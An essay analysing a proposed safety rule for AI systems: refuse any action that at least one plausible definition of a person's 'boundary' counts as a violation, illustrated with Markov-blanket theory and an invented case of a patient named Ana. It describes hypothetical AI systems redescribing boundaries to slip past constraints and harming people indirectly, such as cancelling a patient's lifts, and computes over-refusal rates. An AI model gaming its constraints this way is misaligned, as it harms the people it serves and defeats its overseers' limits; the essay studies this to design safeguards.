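# Forbidding any action that some plausible definition of a boundary counts as a violation

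## Boundaries, redescription and the proposed rule

Some proposals for safe AI forbid a system from crossing the boundary of a person, household or group while it pursues a task. A boundary here is the division between a protected agent and the rest of the world, and reasonable people draw it in different places. A person's boundary could follow her skin, or it could include her home or the notebook she relies on. A cautious response is to use every reasonable definition. Designers would collect these definitions, test each proposed action against all of them, and have the system refuse any action that at least one definition counts as a violation.

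### Why boundaries instead of human values

An ambitious goal for an AI system is to act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Nobody knows how to specify this precisely. Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* (2023) describes a more modest approach, which is to remove the danger of catastrophe first and leave the rest of ethics for later. The first very powerful systems would then need only the small part of morality that keeps people safe.

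Boundaries are a candidate for that small part because they explain why many harmful acts are wrong without any list of what the victim likes. For example, tearing a bacterium's membrane is clearly bad for it, even if we don't know its preferences. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) includes a passage in which Andrew Critch, who did the most to develop the idea, says he wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border.

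Critch also speculates that very different minds could agree on such boundaries. Unlike tastes, which are idiosyncratic, boundaries as he defines them rest on information and causation, which any observer can in principle measure. Living systems that share a world may therefore tend to settle on rules for respecting one another's boundaries. As a precedent, he cites the Belmont Report, the American code for research on human subjects, which requires science, an institution more capable than any of its subjects, to respect their autonomy.

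### Critch's definition

The mathematics starts from the Markov blanket, a notion from statistics. The definition divides the variables that describe the world into an inside, an outside and a layer between them. The layer is a Markov blanket if everything that passes between inside and outside goes through it, so that someone who knows the state of the layer learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives the example of a light that affects the brain only through the signal the eyes send.

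Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines a living system in terms of its boundary. He treats the world as a sequence of complete states, each depending only on the one before, and splits every state into four parts. He calls the inside of the system the viscera (V) and the outside the environment (E). The boundary between them has a passive part (P) and an active part (A). The environment mainly controls P, which serves as the system's perceptions, and the viscera mainly control A, which serves as its actions. Very roughly, a person's retina would belong to P and their moving hand to A.

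Two quantities then measure how well the boundary holds. Infiltration is influence that reaches the inside without going through perception:

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

The primes mark the next moment. The expression is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the present environment still helps to predict the system's next inner state and action for an observer who already knows the system's whole present state, including its perceptions. Exfiltration, I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E), measures how much the present inner state still helps to predict the next perceptions and environment for an observer who already knows the rest of the present state. Critch combines each quantity over time, for instance by averaging it or taking its maximum.

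A perfect boundary has zero infiltration and zero exfiltration. No real boundary does, since viruses get in and brain waves leak out. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" for short. It is approximate because of these leaks, and directed because inward and outward influence have separate channels.

Critch's last condition is that the system makes decisions. A rule that takes only V, A and P as inputs approximately determines its next inner state and action, and those decisions help maintain the whole arrangement. This condition lets him distinguish a crossing from a violation. When two single-celled paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, the DNA crosses each boundary, but each cell opens according to its own decision rule, so on Critch's account neither violates the other.

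### davidad's hope

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made boundaries part of a full safety plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposed that people and AI services build a formal model of the world, that software search for plans inside that model, and that a verifier prove a plan stays within stated limits before anyone carries it out. The limits have to be few and clear enough for people to understand. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that such limits exist. It posits a set of humanly understandable features of the world's course, each scored at zero or below, such that keeping all of them near zero is feasible and makes existential safety highly probable.

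He expected boundaries to supply much of that set. What he was looking for was some property Q that sits between two extremes:

all principles that extrapolated human volition would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

The enormous gap between those ends is the attraction, because Q can leave out nearly everything people care about and still serve its purpose.

davidad also sketched a "night-watchman", a dominant AI system that would guarantee basic security and nothing else. Its score would be the minimum, taken over all citizens, of how far each one's boundary remains unviolated and each one's basic access to resources remains intact. Because the score is a minimum, a million contented citizens cannot make up for one whose boundary the system has broken.

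The plan was always limited in scope. Lakin quotes one explanation of it, according to which such a system could be used against violence or pandemics but probably not against cancer, because cancer develops inside the person's own Markov blanket. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, davidad agreed that protecting boundaries would provide much of safety but not all of it, and that designers would have to specify things like clean water and clean air separately.

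After the 2022 draft grew into Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA, davidad marked the draft as largely outdated. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme was changing course because frontier AI was progressing faster than he had expected. The current director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), judges timely international consensus on a verified "gatekeeper" for powerful systems less likely than before, and the programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical modelling and verification. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, davidad argues that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, whereas from 2016 to 2023 he believed that strategic ability need not come with moral ability. The boundary plan belongs to that earlier view, and anyone who still holds it needs to know which definition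 of a boundary to use.

### How redescription defeats a single definition

Critch's formulas apply to any division of the world into V, A, P and E, but they do not select the division. He notes that the parts need not match distinct regions of space. Before a machine can judge an action, someone has to decide what lies inside the boundary, how to add up leaks over time and how much leakage is too much. Together, these choices define a carving, which is one way of drawing the boundary that is precise enough to determine whether any given action crosses it.

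Reasonable definitions of a boundary soon disagree about what violates it. In the comments on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), a commenter put seven test cases to the idea, and davidad answered them with his own definition. He counts an act as piercing a person's boundary if a simplified model, which treats the person as sensing and acting through normal channels, predicts events less well because of it. He replied that destroying all of a person's food sources without touching their body would almost surely not pierce the boundary, which is why he wanted separate goals for food and water. Lakin answered that it depends on how far out the membrane extends, since one that included property rights could cover the case. The reply to Lakin was that the food belongs to the farmer.

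Another case in the same exchange is somebody enclosing your house in concrete while you are inside. davidad thought this probably does pierce the boundary, because people can normally walk out to nearby streets and now you cannot. He added that if you were effectively imprisoned already, more concrete would make no difference. He answered "maybe" on advertising, which he called a weak point of the whole concept.

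Redescription exploits this looseness by redrawing or renaming the boundary so that a harmful act no longer counts as crossing it. This can happen without malice or lying. Suppose a system searches many plans for the one that scores highest on its task, and its designers have told it to respect "the person's boundary" without defining it. The system then searches over readings of the phrase as well as plans, and it will tend to settle on whichever reading permits the highest-scoring plan.

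Fixing one definition of a boundary in advance stops the definition from drifting, but it still permits every harm that falls outside that definition, including harms that an equally sensible one would have caught. A commenter on Lakin's compilation imagined an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. People die, although the AI never touched anyone's body. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be theft and therefore a violation. That may be right, but it requires expanding the definition of a boundary to include promises.

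Another commenter on Lakin's 2024 post argued that moving the line outward from the start only replaces one failure with another. He suspected that, for any given definition, someone can easily either name ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing the membrane, or show that the definition is unworkable once everybody has such a membrane. For example, a person could declare that her membrane is the whole American state she lives in. She might be safe behind it, but so many other people's membranes would overlap with hers that crossing them would be part of daily life. The comment doesn't prove that every definition fails in one of these ways, as a reply pointed out, but the examples in the thread do fit the pattern.

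### The any-flag rule

The proposed rule leaves each carving as modest as its defenders like and consults all of them together. Call the set of admitted carvings B. It contains those that somebody has judged plausible enough to include, and how designers might generate candidates for it is a separate problem. For a carving b in B and an action a, let V_b(a) be the verdict (no relation to Critch's V for viscera):

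- V_b(a) = 1 if action a crosses the boundary as b draws it. This verdict is a flag.
- V_b(a) = 0 if it does not.

The system may take action a only if

V_b(a) = 0 for every b in B.

A single flag is enough for refusal, whatever the other carvings return. The actions that survive make up the permitted set.

A system that can choose its own definition of "boundary" can justify an action a by finding *some* b in B with V_b(a) = 0, and with a dozen definitions to choose from it will usually find one. The proposed rule requires V_b(a) = 0 for *every* b in B, so the system gains nothing by switching to a more convenient definition. The rule still permits a harm if no definition in B counts it as a violation.

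The definition of "crosses" also has to allow for consent, as the paramecia show. In the 2024 dialogue, davidad gave the human example of a patient who consents to surgery. Without some account of consent, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation. davidad hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would handle such cases, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. This gap matters more under the any-flag rule, because a single carving that ignores consent would be enough to forbid surgery. Each V_b therefore has to return 1 only for crossings that the protected agent has not allowed.

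The rule combines parts of related proposals. None of the works named so far states it in full, though someone may have done so elsewhere. The closest match is a commenter's summary of davidad's 2022 plan, in which the designers interpret their world model conservatively, as a set of models, and accept a policy only if it succeeds with fairly high probability in every one. The hope is that for any treacherous plan, at least one model will show the harm. Falling short in one model is enough to reject a policy, just as violating a boundary under one plausible definition is enough to forbid an action. The night-watchman's minimum over citizens has the same structure, with people in place of models.

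Most writers who directly addressed the plurality of boundaries proposed something other than the any-flag rule. One commenter on Lakin's 2024 post expected to need an "integral over possible membranes", a weighted sum in which individual humans get most of the weight. In such a sum, many small approvals can outweigh one objection, which the any-flag rule forbids. A commenter on the dialogue with davidad suggested that where several boundaries would work, as with property or the sovereignty of towns, people should choose one by preference and could start from whatever the law already protects. That is simpler to build, but it returns to relying on a single boundary. Under *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, someone raised the idea of considering all possible boundaries but immediately called it intractable. The any-flag rule avoids that intractability only by restricting B to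 boundaries that someone finds plausible.

### An invented case: Ana and her household

In an invented case, Ana has a chronic illness and goes into hospital several times a year. Her memory is poor, so she uses her phone in its place, storing her appointments, her medication times, the names of people she has met and notes on her decisions. She lives with her brother. An AI system with access to the family's devices and accounts has one instruction, to reduce Ana's hospital admissions, and must respect her boundary while doing so.

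Its designers have admitted four carvings.

1. **Her body.** The boundary is Ana's skin, and whatever happens beyond it is outside.
2. **Her body, home and possessions.** The boundary also takes in the rooms she lives in and the things she owns. The phone counts here as an object that somebody could take or break.
3. **Her body and phone.** The phone counts here as part of her memory, so its contents lie inside the boundary along with her brain.
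4. **The household as one unit.** Ana, her brother and their shared home are together on the inside, with a single boundary around them.

None of these carvings is eccentric. Skin and the family's fence are both among Critch's own examples, and Lakin hoped to formalize property rights the same way as bodily boundaries. One commenter on his 2024 post held that a family has its own membrane in addition to those of its members. The third carving is the least familiar, but it may be the most important for someone in Ana's position. The system could lower her admissions by deleting a hospital appointment from the phone, which would violate a boundary under the third carving but not under the first.

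The designers still can't avoid the choice by keeping only the widest of the four boundaries. The household boundary covers the most people and the most space, but it doesn't separate Ana from her brother, so nothing that one of them does to the other counts as a violation.

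## Producing the set of boundary definitions

Somebody simply thought up the four boundary definitions in Ana's case. A real project would probably need many more, and it would need a way to tell whether a longer list protects her better.

### Coverage and diversity

For each carving b, let M_b be the set of real violations that b mistakenly passes. Under the any-flag rule, the harms that get past the whole set are those in

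⋂ M_b, taken over all b in B.

An action in this intersection is a real violation that no member flags. Coverage means that the intersection is empty, so at least one member flags each real violation. Diversity means that members miss different violations, so their sets M_b overlap little.

The goal is for at least one definition to catch each violation. When every definition is imperfect, diversity helps because one definition can catch what another misses. Suppose four definitions each miss one violation in ten. Together they miss about one in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same violations. Two definitions can disagree without being diverse in this useful sense, because they may disagree only about harmless acts. Using both then forbids more harmless acts without preventing more violations.

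Ana's set of four boundary definitions misses some violations. Suppose a friend usually drives her to hospital, and the AI system, which was instructed to reduce her admissions, writes to the friend from its own address that Ana no longer needs lifts. Her admissions fall. The message doesn't touch her body, her home, her phone or anyone in her household, so it isn't a violation under any of the four definitions. It would be under a fifth definition that included the arrangements Ana depends on, but only if somebody had thought to add that definition to the set.

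### Writing carvings by hand

Writing definitions by hand is the most direct method, and it lets people read and argue about each one. Critch's examples are a natural start. His list, reproduced in Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, includes skin, fences, firewalls, and social groups that keep apart from each other over a long period. A definition based on the last example might count forcing two such groups back into contact as a violation.

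Critch also warns that by "boundary" he doesn't just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm. An author who follows him strictly would probably leave out Ana's arrangement with her friend, which looks more like a promise than a membrane. A looser definition could include it, but then it's unclear where to stop, since almost anything people care about could become a boundary.

People with similar lives tend to overlook similar definitions, so a list written by one such group will lack whatever they all overlook. A team of healthy engineers could write twenty definitions without ever treating a phone as part of someone's memory. Asking patients, carers and property lawyers for one definition each would probably help more than asking the same engineers for twenty more. Making each definition precise also takes work. If Ana's phone counts as part of her memory, the author has to decide whether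 a software update crosses her boundary, and whether correcting a wrong date in her calendar does.

### Deriving carvings from a causal model

Designers could instead compute Markov blankets from a model of how parts of the world influence one another. In a network whose arrows run from causes to effects, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If there were exactly one such blanket around each person, designers would not need to write a list of boundary definitions.

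The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that, for living agents, the Markov property picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". He is answering Jakob Hohwy, who places the edge of the mind where the senses deliver their input and where motor signals leave, mainly in the spinal cord. Clark says that blankets nest inside one another, from the parts of a cell up to the whole body and beyond. A person gets her evidence about the world through her spectacles while she wears them, but once she loses them, they are just another object in it. With David Chalmers, Clark also devised the case of Otto, whose notebook serves as his memory, much as Ana's phone does for her.

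Hohwy finds it unattractive for a notebook to lie outside one boundary and inside another, because this seems to multiply the agents centred on one organism. Clark answers that an agent need not have a fixed boundary to persist. A caterpillar, for example, remains the same animal when it becomes a butterfly, even though its body and diet change. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on this debate, goes further and argues that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so they have no stable blankets.

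Clark thinks that no blanket is privileged in itself and that the choice among them depends on what one wants to explain, which supports consulting several ways of drawing the boundary. But his view also shows that whether Ana's phone is part of her mind or only informs it can't be settled by restating the question in terms of blankets. One blanket includes the phone and another excludes it, and the calculation gives no reason to protect either.

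Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues are more sceptical in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", a tool that analysts use inside a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real edges in the world. Judea Pearl introduced the concept, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston applied it to living things. In one well-known simulation, Friston let particles interact until they formed a blob, then found a blanket around its core that looked much like a cell membrane. But to find it, he first had to designate the eight most densely connected nodes as "internal". He also counted only the electrochemical influences between particles and ignored the Newtonian forces, a choice that Bruineberg and colleagues say he never justified.

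The example of the knee-jerk reflex shows that the Markov blanket depends on which variable the analyst starts from. A doctor's hammer and the patient's own motor command can both activate the spinal neurons that move the leg. If the analyst treats the motor command as the inside, the blanket includes the spinal neurons, because they are its effect, and the hammer, because it is another cause of that effect. If the analyst starts from the spinal neurons instead, the blanket includes the leg's movement and anyone else who might kick the leg. A safety designer who applied this method mechanically could end up protecting the hammer as part of the patient's boundary.

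The any-flag rule requires only that blankets be plausible boundaries, not real ones. The bigger difficulty is their number. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025), every snapshot of every microscopic element has a blanket, and the number of blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. Many of them surround nothing that anyone wants to protect. Even a rock has reasonably clear boundaries, as *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out. Somebody therefore has to choose which blankets to include, which leads to disputes that statistics alone can't resolve.

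### The moving grasshopper

People and animals also move, and a blanket drawn in the obvious way can't follow them. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, the AI researcher Abram Demski gives an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose space and time are divided into small cells, and each variable describes the physical contents of one cell. A grasshopper sits in the middle cell, then hops left or right depending on what startles it. If the enclosed region includes both landing cells, it always contains some empty air, and if it leaves out either one, it loses the grasshopper whenever it lands there, so no fixed set of cells always encloses all of the grasshopper and nothing else.

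Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because a blanket depends on the probabilities in the model before anyone learns the values of particular variables. A designer could build a model with a single variable that represents the grasshopper wherever it is, but then, as Demski says, she has already identified the agent and no longer needs a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that this argument covers only "structural" blankets, which cut the network along the variables it already has. A blanket can also consist of new variables computed from the old ones. For example, the temperature at the grasshopper's surface keeps its meaning after every hop, even though different cells then determine its value. Demski later added a note to his post conceding that he had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must relate nicely to a causal model. Wentworth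 granted that the most naive set-up lacks some piece about where the agent is.

The role of causation remained in doubt. Demski doubted that Critch's distinction between inward and outward influence would still hold if the new variables had no clear place in a causal network. Another commenter suggested building a second, higher-level causal model and mapping the physical model's states onto it, so that intervening on a cell corresponds to intervening on the grasshopper. This may well work, but the commenter only sketched it.

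For the any-flag rule, this means each carving needs a way to locate the protected person or thing from moment to moment. If all the carvings use the same method, they share its mistakes. For example, if all four of Ana's carvings locate her by her phone, all four put her boundary in the wrong place on a day when she leaves the phone at home.

### Searching for agents in raw data

Some researchers have recently tried to find objects and agents without specifying in advance which variables belong together. Beck and Ramstead's method labels each small element of a system as object, boundary or environment, and the labels can change over time. An element can't switch from object to environment without first becoming part of the boundary. Because many labellings satisfy these conditions, the method favours the one that gives the simplest description of how the whole system moves.

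Beck and Ramstead tried the new method on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row and knocks another ball off the far end. An older method with fixed blankets found a single object centred on the middle ball, regardless of how the balls moved. The new method usually reached one of two answers. In the more common one, the swinging balls are the object and the resting balls are the environment, with a boundary that appears only briefly around collisions. In the other, the resting balls form a boundary between the moving balls on either side. Beck and Ramstead note that people commonly see the toy in both ways.

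Here one set of data supports two sensible ways of drawing the boundaries, and a designer building an ensemble could keep both. Beck and Ramstead ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the run with the best statistical score, so the other runs could supply more candidates. Not all of these would be appealing, since the software sometimes took the burnt stretch of a fuse behind the flame to be the object. Even a reported result can be awkward for protection. In a simulated cell, the software labelled the early, simple membrane and the later, more complex one as different objects. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) identifies the underlying limitation: the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data most strongly support, without guidance about what that blanket should mean or do.

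*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the sharp boundary with a number at each point in space, from 0, where inside and outside are fully coupled, to 1, where they are fully separate. Designers could produce as many boundary definitions as they liked by choosing different cut-offs. But all of these definitions would depend on the same measurement, so a harm that leaves it unchanged would not count as a violation under any of them.

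Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* describes a program that looks for agents specifically. The program discards inactive variables, groups the rest by how much information they share, and tests whether each group has a blanket around it, allowing for a small leak. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. It then sorts the variables of each group into inputs, outputs and internal states. In Zarncke's simulations, the program soon merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted, as well as separate solar panels that responded to sunlight in the same way. It was also likely to misclassify variables that rarely changed.

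These errors could matter a great deal in Ana's home. She and her brother interact all day, so the program might return the household as one agent and never produce a carving for Ana alone. It could also put an emergency contact in the wrong place, because that variable stays the same for years. Zarncke says the method doesn't yet find agents in real-world data. The field is young, and one of its 2025 contributions, Muppidi's *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*, is a bachelor's thesis.

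Experiments would give stronger evidence than passive recordings. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) published a formal causal definition of when an agent is present, and Zarncke compares using it to prodding something to see whether it evades. This is harmless with a simulated agent, but interfering with Ana's phone to see how she reacts could already be a violation.

### Learning carvings from examples

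Designers could also collect actions that people have labelled as violations or as harmless, and train models to predict the labels. Each trained model would serve as a boundary definition. But a set of examples rarely determines a single rule. Suppose that in every labelled violation somebody touched Ana's body without her agreement, and that in every harmless example nobody touched her and she had agreed to what happened. One model could learn to detect touching and another to detect missing agreement, and both would fit all the examples. Their predictions would differ on surgery she has agreed to, which only the first would flag, and on deleting her appointment without her agreement, which only the second would flag.

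D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem across several kinds of model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Many combinations of transmission rate and length of illness fit the early case numbers equally well, because they produce the same early growth, but they predict very different peaks.

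They found the same pattern in medical imaging. They trained several classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the random choices made in training. The classifiers performed almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance varied considerably more on images from a type of camera not in the training data.

For D'Amour and colleagues this was a weakness to detect before anyone deployed a model. Lee, Yao and Finn, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), deliberately produce the competing models. They train one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. In simplified form, training minimizes

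labelled error + λ₁ · overlap + λ₂ · imbalance,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the designers choose. The first term makes every head fit the labelled examples. Overlap is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled collection of data, and it reaches zero when one head's predictions reveal nothing about another's. A head could achieve that by always giving the same answer, so the third term penalizes it if its mix of answers drifts too far from the expected one.

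In the second stage, people label a few of the new cases, and the designers keep the head that handles them best. Lee, Yao and Finn report that this method performs substantially better on heavily underspecified datasets and requires only the unlabelled data and those few labels in addition. They also found that the heads learned meaningful, complementary features of the data that no one had named in advance.

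An any-flag system would keep all the heads, including wrong ones, since heads that disagree can't all be right. Training pushes the heads to disagree wherever the unlabelled cases allow it, even on harmless actions. If two independent heads each flag 20% of proposed actions, the system refuses 36% of them (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), and with four such heads it refuses about 59%. But training doesn't push the heads to disagree about situations missing from the unlabelled data. If that data contains no case like the message to Ana's friend, nothing in the training makes any head flag it.

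### Why new seeds and new wording are not enough

An easy way to enlarge an ensemble is to train the same model again with a new seed. This can produce real disagreement, as it did with the eye-disease classifiers, but nothing directs the disagreement towards violations that the other members miss. If the people labelling the examples thought the message to Ana's friend was harmless, models trained on their labels will tend to classify it as harmless too, whatever the seed. The mistake then appears in every M_b and so in the intersection. The same happens when a misleading cue is so easy to learn that every model learns it. Researchers have studied how much new seeds help in practice using ensembles of reward models, which score an AI system's behaviour during training.

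Rewording has much the same weakness. "Ana's skin", "the surface of Ana's body" and "Ana's physical person" describe nearly the same boundary. A designer who gives a language model ten such phrases may get different verdicts on borderline cases, such as spraying perfume near her. But all ten will probably allow the message to the friend, because none of them mentions anything beyond her body.

It seems more promising to vary the facts that the definitions examine, the people who label their examples, and the way they locate the person. To check the result, designers could ask people who wrote none of the definitions to collect acts that they agree are violations, and then record which definitions flag each act. The record would show which definitions always fail together, and any act that no definition flags would prove that the set's coverage is incomplete.

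A set of definitions that flags every violation in a test may still miss others. If 300 violations are drawn at random and at least one definition flags each of them, designers can be about 95% confident that the set would miss fewer than 1% of violations from the same source. This estimate doesn't apply to kinds of harm that nobody thought to collect. It also doesn't apply to a system that searches for high-scoring plans, because the harmful plans it finds are not a random sample.

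## Combining the verdicts so that one flag is enough

The any-flag rule gives a guarantee that covers every action, however the system arrived at it, provided that the ensemble contains the right definitions of the boundary. Testing a sample of cases cannot give this guarantee.

### The guarantee and its proof

Call a carving correct if it flags all real violations and nothing else. If the correct carving, b*, belongs to the ensemble B, then no permitted action is a violation. The proof takes one line:

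a is permitted ⇒ V_b(a) = 0 for every b in B ⇒ V_b*(a) = 0 ⇒ a is not a violation.

Nobody needs to know which definition in the set is correct. The others can be badly wrong, because a wrong definition can add refusals but can't cancel a flag from the correct one, b*.

The premise is stronger than necessary. Four carvings that all make mistakes can together provide the full guarantee if each real violation is flagged by at least one of them. The proof also assumes that the system foresees what its actions will do. If it doesn't expect a software update to erase Ana's calendar, even the correct carving won't flag the update.

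Now suppose the designers add a carving c. Writing P(B) for the permitted set,

P(B ∪ {c}) = P(B) ∩ {a : V_c(a) = 0}.

Adding a carving c removes any actions that c flags from the permitted set, and no later addition can restore them. Including every doubtful carving therefore can't let a new harm through, but it can forbid many useful actions, even when there are only four carvings.

### Five actions in Ana's case

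Suppose Ana's system is considering the five options below, and she hasn't agreed to any of them in advance. The columns are the four carvings from her case.

| Action | 1. Body | 2. Body, home and possessions | 3. Body and phone | 4. Household | Any-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Ana for permission | – | – | flag | – | refuses |
| Enter uninvited to stop a gas leak | – | flag | – | flag | refuses |
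| Get her brother to hide her car keys | – | flag | – | – | refuses |
| Get the bus company to drop her stop, so that she goes out less | – | – | – | – | permits |
| Do nothing about the leak, if only acts count | – | – | – | – | permits |
| Do nothing about the leak, if omissions count | flag | flag | flag | flag | refuses |

A text message adds something to the phone, which carving 3 treats as part of Ana's memory. Under the other carvings, the message is only something for her to read. Sending in an uninvited repairer crosses the walls of her home, which lie inside carvings 2 and 4. The car keys are among her possessions, so carving 2 flags hiding them. The household carving doesn't flag it, because her brother and the keys are both inside that boundary and the system has only talked to him. The bus stop lies outside all four boundaries.

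The rule therefore permits only the bus plan and inaction, or only the bus plan if omissions count as violations. It forbids the system from asking Ana a question or stopping the gas, but allows it to strand her at home.

This doesn't contradict the proof. If the bus plan violates Ana's boundary, then the ensemble lacks coverage and the proof's premise is false. Someone could answer that the plan wrongs her without crossing any boundary. In that case the guarantee holds, but it protects her from less than she would want.

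The ensemble did stop the system from hiding the keys. Carving 1 flags none of the four acts in the table, so a system that could choose its own definition could have hidden the keys as well. Adding a fifth carving that includes the arrangements Ana depends on would rule out the bus plan too, leaving only inaction, or nothing at all if omissions count as violations. Ana could make the text message permissible by agreeing to receive messages when she first gets the system, since a carving flags only crossings she hasn't allowed.

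### How false alarms add up

The earlier arithmetic for independent heads also gives the rate of needless refusals. If each of n carvings wrongly flags a share p of harmless actions, and their mistakes are independent, the rule refuses a share 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of all harmless actions. With 20 carvings that are each wrong about 5% of them, this comes to

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

To keep the combined false-positive rate at 5%, each of the 20 boundary definitions could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of harmless actions.

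The same arithmetic applies when doctors combine several diagnostic tests and treat a single positive result as enough. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give two names for this rule, "believe the positive" and "Any+". According to Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers in Santiago, Chile, combined four tests this way to estimate how many people had been infected with the Covid virus. Böttcher and colleagues also point out that testers can stop at the first positive result without changing the diagnosis. An AI system could likewise refuse an action after one flag, but it would have to check all 20 carvings before permitting an action.

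The 64% figure assumes that the 20 carvings make mistakes independently. If they all wrongly flag the same 5% of harmless actions, the rule refuses only that 5%, but if each wrongly flags a different 5%, the rule refuses every harmless action. Without knowing how the mistakes are correlated, designers can conclude only that the rule refuses between 5% and 100% of harmless actions.

Diversity among the carvings reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that an Any+ combination clears more healthy people if the tests tend to raise false alarms about the same people. The ideal ensemble would thus consist of carvings that miss different violations but wrongly flag the same harmless acts. Designing for both seems hard, because whatever makes two carvings judge harmless acts similarly is likely to make them judge violations similarly too.

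If the 20 carvings are really four ideas, each in five wordings that always give the same verdict, needless refusals fall from 64% to about 19%. A low refusal rate may therefore just mean that the ensemble lacks variety. At the opposite extreme, two carvings that always give opposite verdicts would catch every violation, but only by forbidding every action the system proposes.

### Truth on every sharpening

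Philosophers reached a similar rule while asking what makes a vague sentence true. If Herbert is borderline bald, "Herbert is bald" seems neither true nor false. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, considers every way of making such a sentence completely precise that is consistent with what its words already mean. He calls these admissible specifications, and they are often known as sharpenings. On this view, called supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

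In these terms, each carving is a sharpening of the word "boundary", and the any-flag rule permits an action only if "this action does not cross Ana's boundary" is true on every sharpening in the ensemble. Fine adds an operator D, meaning "it is definitely the case that". The any-flag rule permits an action only if D(it does not cross), whereas a system that can pick its own definition permits it unless D(it crosses). The two differ only on borderline cases, such as the text message, the uninvited entry and the hidden keys in Ana's table.

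Fine's main argument for his view is that vague words can be connected. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because no sharpening makes it both, whereas "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is as indefinite as its parts. A simpler theory would give "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" a third value, indefinite, and work out the values of longer sentences from the values of their parts. It would have to give both longer sentences the same value, because each joins two indefinite parts. To get them right, one also has to look at how the border of "pink" moves together with the border of "red".

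The same thing happens with land when some reasonable maps put a strip in Ana's garden and all the others put it in her neighbour's. A robot that digs there without permission definitely crosses somebody's boundary, but whose boundary it crosses depends on the map. A designer who checked each garden separately would get two uncertain answers and miss the certain violation. The any-flag rule forbids the digging, but the refusal alone doesn't show whether a violation is certain or only possible.

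The match with supervaluationism is imperfect. Fine's condition covers every admissible sharpening, while an ensemble contains only the carvings somebody has written or generated. The bus plan is not a crossing under any of Ana's four carvings, but it may be a borderline case under the ordinary meaning of "boundary". Fine also allows that "admissible" may itself be vague, and "plausible" may be vague too.

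A deeper difference is that the proof of the guarantee assumes one carving is correct, while Fine treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning, so no carving needs to be the correct one. On his view the result needs restating: if the ensemble contains every admissible carving, each permitted action definitely crosses no boundary.

How reasonable the refusals are depends on whether one carving is correct. If one is, but nobody knows which, then texting Ana might be a violation, and refusing avoids that risk. If the meaning of "boundary" doesn't settle the question, there is no hidden violation to avoid, so refusing needs some other justification, such as preventing a system from exploiting vague wording. Fine later proposed a different approach to vagueness, but the any-flag rule doesn't depend on which theory of truth is right.

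### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

Machine learning has a closer relative, which does assume that one hypothesis is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study classifiers that may decline to answer. They measure such a classifier by its risk, which is its error rate on the cases it answers, and by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers. (This is a different sense of "coverage" from the condition on ensembles.)

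Their method starts with a class F of possible hypotheses and a set of labelled examples. The hypotheses in F that classify every example correctly form what they call the version space. The "consistent selective strategy" then handles each new case as follows:

1. If all hypotheses in the version space give the same answer, return that answer.
2. If any two of them disagree, decline to answer.

A classifier that answers only when every hypothesis in the version space agrees never makes a mistake, provided that F contains the true hypothesis and the labels have no errors. The true hypothesis then fits every example and stays in the version space, so a unanimous answer must match it. The same proof covers the any-flag rule. The main difference is that the classifier answers "violation" only when the hypotheses are unanimous, whereas the any-flag rule forbids the action whether the flag is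 unanimous or the verdict is split.

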